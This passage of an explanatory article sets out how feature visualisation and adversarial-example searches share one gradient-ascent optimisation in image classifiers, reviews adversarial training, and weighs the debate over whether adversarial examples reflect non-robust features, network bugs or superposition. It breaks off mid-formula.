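# Using feature visualisation to generate adversarial images and study ambiguous predictions

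## How one optimisation produces both feature visualisations and adversarial images

Feature visualisation, sometimes called activation maximisation, changes an image step by step until it strongly activates a chosen part of a neural network. That part may be a single neuron, a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image), a direction in activation space, or the output for a class such as "paper towel". Researchers usually look at the resulting pictures to learn what the network responds to. If the same procedure starts from a photograph and targets a class to which the photograph does not belong, it can produce an adversarial example, an image that differs only slightly from the photograph but receives a wrong label.

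If the optimisation stops as soon as the label changes, the new image lies just past the boundary between the two predictions. An adversarial data set contains such images, the photographs they came from, the original labels and the new predictions. Researchers can use it to study where a network's predictions change and which inputs are close to a boundary. Most of the evidence is about image classifiers, many of them small or old by 2026 standards.

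### Logits, margins and the decision boundary

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 values, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. From these the network computes one score per class, the logit, and its prediction is the class with the highest logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

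pₖ(x) = exp(zₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x))

Here zₖ(x) is the logit of class k for the image x, and the sum runs over all classes. It follows that the ratio of two classes' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. For the predicted class p and a rival class r, this difference is the margin:

m(x) = zₚ(x) − zᵣ(x)

A margin of 0.3 makes the predicted class 1.35 times as probable as the rival, or 57% against 43% if the other classes have almost no probability. A margin of 6 gives 99.75% against 0.25%. The decision boundary is the set of images with a margin of zero, where the two highest-scoring classes tie.

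The margin is a difference between outputs, while an image's distance from the boundary is measured in input space, as the size of the smallest change to the pixel values that produces a tie. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, call the first the "logit margin" and reserve "margin" for the distance, so the meaning of "margin" can vary between papers.

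Moving an image towards or away from the boundary requires the gradient of a logit with respect to the image. During training, the backpropagation algorithm computes how the network's error would change with each weight, and the training procedure adjusts the weights accordingly. With the weights fixed, the same algorithm can compute how a logit would change with each pixel value. This gradient is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel value. Adding a small multiple of it to the image raises the logit a little. Repeating this step with a fresh gradient each time is called gradient ascent, and both feature visualisation and most adversarial attacks consist of this process.

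### The two objectives

A feature visualisation of class k starts from noise and looks for an image x that solves this problem:

maximise zₖ(x) − λR(x)

R is a regulariser, a term that grows when the image becomes rough or unnatural, and λ sets its weight. An adversarial search starts from a seed image x₀, normally a photograph that the network classifies correctly, and looks for a perturbation δ, the difference between the changed image and the seed:

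minimise ‖δ‖ subject to zₚ(x₀ + δ) − zᵣ(x₀ + δ) = 0

The bars stand for the size of the perturbation. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) define a network's robustness at an image in almost the same way, as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Their algorithm can end exactly on the boundary, so they lengthen the final perturbation by 2% to cross it.

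Feature visualisation is written as a maximisation and the search for adversarial images as a minimisation, but this difference is mostly one of notation. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) could not solve the constrained problem exactly, so they minimised a constant times the size of the perturbation plus the network's loss for the class they wanted, which is low when the network gives that class a high probability. Minimising this sum is the same as maximising the evidence for the class minus a penalty for distance from the photograph. This is the objective of feature visualisation with a different R.

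*Optimizing inputs*, a deep learning lecture by Fleuret, gives one short program for feature visualisation and another for adversarial images, and their loops are nearly the same. The first program starts from faint noise and takes 250 steps that raise the "paper towel" logit of VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, while lowering a penalty on sharp edges. (ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.) The second starts from a photograph and takes 15 steps that raise the loss of AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, for the label it first assigned. AlexNet labelled a photograph of a Weimaraner, a breed of dog, as a Labrador retriever after two steps, a brush kangaroo after five and a sundial after seven. The total change was about 1% of the photograph's size, with both measured as the square root of the sum of squared values. A photograph of a desktop computer kept its label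 until the fourteenth step, when the label changed to desk.

| | Feature visualisation | Adversarial search |
|---|---|---|
| Start | noise or a plain grey image | a photograph |
| Target | a higher logit for one class, or a higher activation elsewhere | a margin of zero, or just below |
| Constraint | smoothness or natural image statistics | closeness to the photograph |
| Stopping rule | a number of steps or a level of activation | a change of label |

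Each row can change independently of the others, and some methods combine settings from both kinds of image. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) notes that unconstrained ascent from a random image tends to produce noise that activates the chosen unit, while the same ascent from a real image easily produces an adversarial example. Feature accentuation also starts from a photograph, but it limits the change with a penalty on activations in an inner layer.

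Raising a class's logit does not guarantee that the network will predict that class. As Nguyen and colleagues observe in the same survey, an image optimised for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the logit of "impala", a similar antelope, and may raise it even more. Optimising the softmax probability avoids this, since a class can only gain probability if others lose it. However, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got better-looking images from logits. They suggest that the easiest way to raise a probability is often to push down the evidence for the alternatives, though they allow that softmax may just be harder to optimise through. Pushing down the alternatives is unhelpful for a visualisation, but it suits an adversarial search, because lowering the predicted class's logit closes the margin just as well as raising the rival's.

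### The first adversarial and fooling images

Adversarial examples of this kind came out of work on what a network's units respond to. In the first half of their 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the photographs that most activate particular units and random combinations of units. In the second half, they looked for the smallest perturbation that makes a network give an image a chosen label. They got AlexNet to label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065 over 64 examples. If that figure is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, as in their experiments on digits, it is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

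The digits came from MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten numerals. Perturbations of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but half of the predictions were still correct. The direction of a perturbation must therefore matter as well as its size. These directions were not entirely specific to one network. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the training data and fed the second with images made to fool the first. The second network misclassified 5.9% of them, and 43% when they enlarged the perturbations to 0.1. Random noise of that size caused errors on less than 3% of images.

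A year later, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated images without starting from a photograph. They wanted images to which a network gives a high probability for some class, and expected, or at least hoped, that the images would be recognisable. Their main tool was an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of images and keeps those that score higher. For AlexNet, images built from regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88% across the 1,000 classes, and many exceeded 99.99%, although people could not have named the objects. Images of pixel static reached a median of only 22%, but still exceeded 99% for 45 classes. They also used gradient ascent, starting from the average ImageNet image with a little noise and continuing until the network's confidence in the target class reached 99.99%. The results were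 mostly unrecognisable. Nguyen and colleagues called the images from both methods "fooling images".

Small networks can make confident predictions about meaningless images with little or no optimisation. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed random noise to a network they had trained on MNIST. For 98% of the samples, the network gave some digit a probability above 50%, with an average of 93%. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, a single gradient step from noise towards a chosen class made the network predict that class about three times in four, but only one time in four for "airplane", the hardest class.

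Fooling images have the same starting point as feature visualisations but look like adversarial perturbations. They are optimised without a regulariser. When Nguyen and colleagues added one in 2014, the images became more recognisable and the network's confidence in them fell slightly.

### What regularisers do

Without a regulariser, gradient ascent fills the image with fine, high-contrast patterns. Olah and colleagues trace only part of this to the architecture. Many networks shrink the image by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring ones, and each of these operations leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The problem persists beyond the networks they studied. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports artefacts like those of adversarial examples when the target is a direction that stands for a concept, such as "boat". In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualises features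 inside image-generating diffusion models, high-frequency noise is still the main failure that the regularisers have to prevent.

Smoothness penalties reduce the noise directly. The most common is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress real edges, which contain high frequencies too. The penalty in Fleuret's program compares the image with a blurred copy at several sizes, which spreads detail over coarse and fine scales. The resulting images contain recognisable parts, such as the legs of a king crab, along with rectangular shapes that Fleuret attributes to the plates and tables in photographs of crabs.

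Random transformations instead shift, rotate or rescale the image by a small random amount before each step, so a pattern survives only if it activates the target in many positions. This suppresses noise that depends on exact pixel alignment. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels at each of 2,560 steps. Newer methods often combine the two approaches. *SALVE* (2025), for example, uses random transformations with a total variation penalty and a penalty on large pixel values.

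The Fourier parameterisation stores the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the optimisation adjusts the waves instead of the pixels. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Olah and colleagues therefore scale the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy, which makes a step of a given size change broad shapes more than fine texture. This leaves the objective and its maxima unchanged, but it changes the path of the ascent and therefore which maximum it is likely to reach. Olah and colleagues could not determine whether the method only speeds up the ascent or also regularises. A stricter version called MACO, which *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) adopts, fixes the strength of every wave and lets the optimisation change only its phase, that is, where its crests fall.

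*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) shows most clearly how much these choices matter. It uses versions of CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text instead of choosing between fixed classes. Fort and Whitaker optimised an image to match a description in three ways. Changing the pixels directly gave an adversarial pattern. Adding random transformations and averaging over three networks gave some structure but no coherent picture. When they also built the image as a sum of layers at resolutions from 1×1 to 224×224, and optimised all the layers at once, they got recognisable scenes after 100 steps. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), which borrows the technique, describes it as an adversarial attack on a neutral grey base image.

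Fort and Whitaker conclude that adversarial examples may be a symptom of optimisation that ignores the structure of natural images, rather than a basic limitation of classifiers. The first half seems right, since their regulariser determines which kind of image the ascent finds. But the adversarial patterns still exist when the search avoids them. The network gives both kinds of image a high score, and an attacker can leave out the regulariser. Fort and Whitaker themselves note that large models still had adversarial examples in 2025, and that no remedy worked at scale.

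A strong regulariser can make the images harder to interpret. If the program restricts the search to images that a second, generative network can produce, the results look most like photographs, but it is hard to tell which features come from the classifier and which from the generator.

### A worked example of distance

Goodfellow and colleagues used only a linear model to explain why a perturbation that nobody notices can change a prediction. If the margin is linear in the pixel values near a photograph, with gradient g, then a perturbation δ changes the margin by the sum of the products of g and δ over all values. When every value moves by the same tiny amount, each in the direction that lowers the margin, the contributions add up. The effect on the margin grows with the number of values, while the change to each value stays tiny.

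There are two common ways of measuring the perturbation. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The maximum-change distance, written L∞, is the largest change to any one value. For a linear margin Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the exact distance to the boundary in both:

L2 distance = m / ‖g‖₂

maximum-change distance = m / ‖g‖₁

‖g‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared gradient values, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values.

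If an image has 150,528 values and each gradient value is 0.01 in size, then ‖g‖₁ is 1,505 and ‖g‖₂ is 3.88. A margin of 0.3 closes when every value changes by 0.3/1,505, or about 0.0002, which is an L2 distance of 0.3/3.88, or 0.077. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness, so a change of 0.0002 is about a twentieth of one level, and rounding would erase it when the image was saved. Changing 7,650 of the values (5%) by one full level would also close the margin, and that change would survive in the file. A margin of 6 needs 20 times as much change, which is still only about one level for every value.

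Random changes barely move the margin, because their contributions mostly cancel. A random perturbation twice as long as the one that closes the margin of 0.3 would typically shift that margin by about 0.0015. This agrees with a test by Fleuret, who drew 1,000 random perturbations, each twice as long as a successful adversarial one, and found that none changed the label.

Now make the gradient of the first image 100 times smaller and leave its margin at 0.3.

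| Margin | Probabilities | Size of each gradient value | Maximum-change distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% / 43% | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.077 |
| 6 | 99.75% / 0.25% | 0.01 | 0.004 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 57% / 43% | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 7.7 |

The image in the last row is as close to a tie as the first, yet it is five times as far from the boundary as the image the network is almost certain about. So an ambiguous prediction isn't necessarily easy to flip. That depends on the margin divided by the steepness of its slope, and the slope can't be worked out from the probabilities. For example, multiplying all of a network's logits by 20 raises a margin of 0.3 to 6 and the stated confidence from 57% to 99.75%, but the gradient grows by the same factor and the boundary doesn't move.

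Real networks are only approximately linear, and only over short distances, so the figure of 7.7 is less reliable than 0.077. The gradient may well grow along the way, in which case the boundary is closer than estimated. To allow for this, the *DeepFool* algorithm treats the network as linear, moves to where the boundary would then be, computes a new gradient there and repeats until the label changes. The distance it finds is an upper limit, and the shortest distance to the boundary may be smaller.

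*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) compared rankings by margin and by distance in networks built to resist attack, to test whether small margins go with short distances. The rank correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order. The margin was a good guide to distance in most of the networks and a poor one in a few.

### Adversarial training and robust networks

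The networks that Ngnawé and colleagues examined had gone through adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. A network is called robust if this training makes small perturbations change its predictions less often. In an early version of the method, Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to ordinary images and to copies perturbed by one gradient step, and they made new copies as the network changed. On MNIST, this cut the error rate on such perturbed images from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network still misclassified one, its average confidence in the wrong digit was still high at 81%, down from 98%.

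Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that later work has mostly followed:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss, y for the correct label and S for the set of permitted perturbations, typically all those that change no value by more than a fixed amount. The inner part is an adversarial search, the outer part ordinary training on what the search finds. For the search they used projected gradient descent, which takes a step that raises the loss and then, if the image has left the permitted set, moves it back to the nearest point inside.

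This search is also gradient ascent from a photograph, but it looks for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed limit instead of stopping at the smallest one that changes the label, so it may carry an image well past the boundary. The best networks that Mądry and colleagues trained were still 89% accurate on MNIST and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried. A network is therefore robust to some degree, against a particular set of perturbations and within a particular limit.

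### Images ambiguous to people and images ambiguous only to the network

A prediction is ambiguous when two or more classes have almost equal logits, though people may find the image clear. Adversarial examples can supply any number of such cases. The logits change continuously along a straight line from a photograph of a dog to its adversarial version, so the two leading classes must tie at some point on the way. The network's prediction is ambiguous at that point, but a person still sees the same photograph.

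Other images are ambiguous to people as well. A hurried numeral may be halfway between a 4 and a 9, and a network that gives both about the same score then reflects a real ambiguity in the image. Labels can also create ambiguity. ImageNet assigns one class to each photograph, but a photograph of a desktop computer will often show a desk too. When Fleuret's optimisation turned one of these labels into the other, the new label may not have been much of a mistake, though "sundial" was clearly wrong for a Weimaraner.

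Fooling images are the reverse case, meaningless to people and unambiguous to the network. Nguyen and colleagues explained them in 2014 by the way classifiers divide the space of inputs. A classifier assigns every possible image to some class, so a class's region can be far larger than the part real photographs occupy. An image may lie deep inside the region, with a large margin, and still be far from any photograph. Softmax makes this worse, because the probabilities must sum to one and an ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these".

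A scrawled numeral and a slightly altered photograph may both score 57% against 43%, so the margin cannot distinguish them. Telling them apart requires asking people what they see in the altered image as well as in its seed, because a perturbation large enough to cross a distant boundary may also change what people see.

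## Training sets built from optimised images: what a classifier learns from them

A perturbation too faint for people to notice may still contain real information about its target class. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this by training new classifiers on optimised images and measuring how well they recognised ordinary ones. The classifiers did much better than chance, which they should not have done if the perturbations only exploited accidents in one network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that image collections contain patterns that predict the class well, even though people cannot see them and a small perturbation can reverse them. If so, an adversarial data set would record these patterns as well as one network's mistakes.

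### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E stands for the average over the data. The feature is robust if the correlation survives the most damaging permitted perturbation of each image:

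E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the label on ordinary images but loses that correlation under attack. Ordinary training does not favour robust features over non-robust ones, so a classifier can rely on an invisible texture as much as on a pointed ear if both predict the label equally well. Adversarial training discourages reliance on non-robust features because its perturbations make them misleading.

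Ilyas and colleagues work out the consequences exactly for two classes whose images follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. Suppose the class averages are 2 units apart along one direction, where each class has a standard deviation of 1, and 0.2 units apart along a second, where the standard deviation is 0.1. Both directions separate the classes equally well, so an ordinary classifier relies on both. But a perturbation of length 0.2 covers only a tenth of the gap along the first direction and the whole gap along the second. For a given total variance, an attacker can do the least damage when the data vary equally in all directions. Robust training makes the classifier treat the data as if they varied more evenly than they do.

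### Images that match a robust network's activations

If non-robust features in the data cause the vulnerability, then removing them from the training images should produce a more robust classifier without any adversarial training. Nobody can list these features and delete them, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter. They took an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, for CIFAR-10. Its second-to-last layer, g, holds the activations from which the last layer computes the logits, and therefore every feature the network uses. For each training image x they looked for a new image x′ with nearly the same activations:

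minimise ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂

The method is feature visualisation with a whole layer's activations as the target. The search started from a randomly chosen training image other than x and took 1,000 steps. The finished image received the label of x. Because the starting image was unrelated to that label, features left over from it could not predict the label on average. The method relies on the optimisation leaving features outside g roughly unchanged.

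Ilyas and colleagues trained a new classifier on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they built another training set by matching the activations of a standard network. All accuracies below are for the original CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training images | Training method | No attack | Attack of L2 size 0.25 | Attack of L2 size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
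| Original | adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Matched to the robust network | ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Matched to the standard network | ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a change with an L2 size of 0.5 averages a little over two brightness levels per value. Ordinary training on the images matched to the robust network gave considerable robustness, though much less than adversarial training did. Lengthening the attacks to as many as 2,500 steps lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. Classifiers with other architectures gave the same results, so the images did not merely encode the first network's weights.

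Part of the shortfall comes from the difference between optimised images and photographs. Under attacks of size 0.25, a classifier trained on the matched images was 77% accurate on those images, 62% on new images made the same way, and 48% on ordinary test images.

Images matched to the robust network resemble x, the image whose activations they share, while those matched to the standard network mostly resemble the random image the search started from. A standard network can therefore have nearly the same activations for two images that look clearly different to people.

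### The same visualisation on standard and robust networks

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper by the same six researchers, examined this difference. It compared standard and robust ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 of ImageNet's animal classes into nine, such as dog, bird and insect. The researchers first matched activations again, this time limiting how much the starting image could change. A small change brought the standard network's activations close to the target's, but the robust network's did not come close until the limit was far larger than the perturbations used in its training.

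They then ran feature visualisation on single units of the second-to-last layer:

maximise R(x₀ + δ)ᵢ

R(x)ᵢ is the activation of unit i for the image x, and x₀ is a photograph or noise. The search used no regulariser and took 200 steps of L2 size 1. The nominal limit of 1,000 on the total distance had no effect, since two images of 224 by 224 pixels can never be more than 388 apart.

On the standard network, the activation rose easily, but the images often still resembled their starting points or contained abstract patterns that meant nothing to people. On the robust network, the same procedure produced recognisable features. A given unit yielded the same concept from different starting images, and the test photographs that activated the unit most strongly also showed that concept. Engstrom and colleagues also visualised VGG16, which they found gave the best images among standard networks.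 They used random shifts and rotations as a regulariser. This improved the images, but they were still much harder to recognise than the robust network's images, which were made without regularisation.

Adversarial training thus affects the images much as a regulariser does, but it works through the network's weights rather than the optimisation. Engstrom and colleagues count this as an advantage, because nothing in the picture comes from an added preference for natural-looking images. Ilyas and colleagues similarly object that regularisers hide patterns a standard network uses. However, the recognisable pictures come from the robust network, so they cannot show what the standard one relies on. The robust network is also less accurate. On Restricted ImageNet its accuracy was 92.4% against 98.0% for the standard ResNet-50, and on the full ImageNet 57.9% against 76.1%. Under attacks of L2 size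 3, the robust network was more accurate, with 81.9% against 4.7% on Restricted ImageNet and 35.2% against 0.1% on the full ImageNet.

Engstrom and colleagues compared the pictures by eye. They chose some of the displayed units at random, which guards against cherry-picking, but they report no test in which viewers named what they saw.

They also used the robust network to edit photographs, raising one unit's activation until it exceeded every other activation in the layer. This added stripes or red limbs to the picture but left most of its content in place.

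### Adversarial examples labelled with their target class

Filtering the data shows that a classifier can do without many non-robust features. It does not show how much those features can teach on their own. For that, Ilyas and colleagues took each training image x, chose a target class t and searched for a nearby image that a standard network would assign to t:

minimise L(x′, t) subject to ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε

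L is the network's loss for class t. The limit ε was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, which is about two brightness levels per value in both, and the search took 100 steps. The new image was then labelled t, so a picture that anyone would call a dog could be labelled a frog in the training set.

In one version of the training set, they picked the target at random for each image. In the other, every class had a fixed target, the next class in the list, so all birds were labelled "cat" and all cats "deer". They trained new classifiers on these images alone and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels.

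| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next-class targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. Results on Restricted ImageNet are harder to compare with chance, because 118 of its 203 original classes are dogs. The classifiers also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of similar photographs, scoring 55% when trained with random targets and 44% with next-class targets.

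To see how a classifier trained on wrong labels can still predict correctly, suppose that dogs and cats differ in shape and in a faint texture, and that a small perturbation can change only the texture.

| Image | Shape | Texture | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog perturbed towards "cat" (training) | dog | cat | cat |
| Cat perturbed towards "dog" (training) | cat | dog | dog |
| Ordinary dog (test) | dog | dog | dog |

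The training labels look wrong to people, who judge these images by shape, but they match the texture. When the target labels are chosen at random, a dog shape is equally likely to have either label, and only the texture predicts the label. A classifier that learns to use texture will then classify ordinary dogs correctly, because they also have the texture of a dog.

Next-class targets make a harder test, because shape now predicts the training label as well as texture does. But a classifier that learns "dog shape means cat" will misclassify every ordinary dog, so the test results indicate which kind of feature the classifier relies on. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, it predicted the correct class 43.7% of the time and the next class in the list 16.2% of the time. The remaining 40% of its predictions were for other classes.

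Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure using a robust network to generate the perturbations. Such small perturbations hardly change the features a robust network uses, so the images should gain few features of their target class. As one would expect from training on wrong labels, the classifier trained on next-class targets now chose the next class 65.5% of the time and the correct class only 5.8% of the time.

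These results suggest why perturbations made for one network often fool another, as Szegedy and colleagues observed in 2013. Two networks trained on similar data would learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples after ordinary training. This pattern fits the explanation, although five architectures is a small sample.

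### Objections and replies

The online machine learning journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment on these experiments. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that two commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently reproduced the relabelling experiment's effect, although both had been sceptical. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what the effect means. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, for example, saw non-robust features as one case of a wider problem, that networks rely on superficial correlations.

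In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features. He took ten linear features from a robust classifier, proved that small perturbations could not overturn them, and trained a linear model on these features alone. With the random-target images, the model reached 23.5% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, well above chance. The CIFAR-10 classifier in the original paper scored 63.3%; the 88% that Goh uses for comparison is the Restricted ImageNet figure. More complex robust features might account for more of the classifier's accuracy. With the next-class images, the linear model reached only 6.8%, which is below chance and gives no sign of leakage.

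The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they made the next-class set partly because of this concern. Suppose a robust feature has the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature is initially unrelated to them, so even this small shift creates a slight correlation that a classifier can learn. With next-class labels, the feature is already strongly tied to the wrong class, and the shift is too small to reverse that. In the team's own control, a classifier trained on random-target images made with a robust network still scored 25.2%, which fits Goh's result. The next-class figure of 43.7% is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the higher random-target figure of 63.3%.

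A separate objection concerns the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such features in linear models that tell trucks from frogs. A linear feature's usefulness under attack equals its ordinary usefulness minus a penalty proportional to the size of the attack. None of the basic patterns he examined was both useful and non-robust, but he could construct such features by adding up many weak, fragile patterns or by mixing a useful, robust pattern with a useless, fragile one. The sum is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The mixture also satisfies the definition, even though its useful part is robust.

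Engstrom and colleagues accepted that their definition allows such mixtures, but argued that the next-class experiment rules them out as the explanation. An attack on a mixture would reverse only its useless part, and the useful part would still indicate the original class. A classifier trained on the new labels would therefore learn the wrong association and fail on ordinary images.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful feature. He trained one ResNet18 (an 18-layer classifier) as the network to attack and ten more from different random starting weights. He then searched for a perturbation that would change the first network's prediction to t while the other ten kept the correct label y:

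minimise L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

Here f is the attacked network and the fᵢ are the other ten. The resulting perturbations worked on f but rarely on a newly trained network. When Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with them, the new classifier learned the wrong labels.

| Perturbations | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network | New classifier: correct class | New classifier: next class |
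|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, ordinary search | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, Nakkiran's search | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Maximum change, ordinary search | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Maximum change, Nakkiran's search | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

His L2 perturbations had a limit of 2.5, five times the limit Ilyas and colleagues used. His other perturbations changed each pixel value by at most eight brightness levels.

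Nakkiran also built a problem without any fragile features. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per value. A ResNet18 was trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. It then changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. It had still been robust after a single pass through the data, so in this case the vulnerability came from fitting the noise.

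Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features, and that removing a network's flaws would therefore not eliminate such examples. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer between networks and that networks trained on them learned nothing, as one would expect if transfer depends on shared features.

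That seems a fair answer to the main objection, but another part of the reply is weaker. Nakkiran suggested that an ordinary attack mixes useful features with arbitrary noise. Engstrom and colleagues responded that if such an attack added only a few useful features, the new classifier would mostly follow the robust features and choose the next class, whereas theirs chose the correct class far more often. In Nakkiran's replication with maximum-change attacks, however, the classifier chose the next class 40.4% of the time and the correct class 23.7% of the time. The preference for non-robust features thus depends on the kind of attack and its settings.

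The search method used to build an adversarial data set partly determines what we can learn from its images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the effect had much to do with perturbations. He trained a classifier on unaltered images labelled only with another network's mistakes, and it still did well on the original test set. He also trained a classifier to recognise handwritten digits from pictures of clothing labelled with a digit network's predictions. Engstrom and colleagues attributed these results to the same process. If a network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may call a horse in a field a frog. A new classifier trained on that mistake learns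 to associate green with frogs, which is often correct. A network's errors can therefore pass on its features even when the images are unaltered, although in the relabelling experiment the perturbations cause those errors.

### Interference between features that share neurons

A rival account looks for the cause in how networks store features. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space. A layer with 500 neurons has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but a network can represent many more features if it lets their directions overlap. This is called superposition. Its cost is interference, because activating one feature slightly changes the apparent strength of others:

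reading of feature j = aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

aᵢ is the true activation of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, and vⱼ · vᵢ measures the overlap, which is zero for directions at right angles. An ordinary image activates few features at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many together. If feature j has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 200 others, activating each of those at a strength of 0.1 adds 1.0 to its reading. The perturbation would look like noise, because the 200 features need have nothing in common except their overlap with feature j.

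Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea, which Elhage and colleagues had raised in 2022. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features in superposition when each feature occurs rarely, so Gorton and Lewis could control the amount of superposition by changing how often features occurred. Across 30 networks, attacks generally did more damage when there was more superposition, except for a temporary dip in damage where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training in turn reduced the number of features per neuron, and in one comparison the standard network had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

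Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a full-sized image classifier, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of standard and robust ResNet18s trained on ImageNet. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds each set of activations from a few directions in a large collection. The autoencoders rebuilt the robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, and could think of no other explanation. But a robust network that ignores non-robust features may have fewer features to store, so the account of Ilyas and colleagues would predict the same result.

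Adversarial examples also activated more of the autoencoders' features than ordinary images did. In the last stage of the network, a multi-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, though a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

Gorton and Lewis argue that the relabelling result occurs because a perturbation contains combinations of interfering but useful features, from which a new classifier can learn. They did not repeat the experiment.

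Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the form an attack should take and checked it. Their artificial task gives a network some amount of evidence for each of several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to compress the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because the right answer is always computable, an attack counts only if it changes the prediction and leaves the right answer the same. For a move from class s to class t, the most effective perturbation of a given L2 size is

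δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

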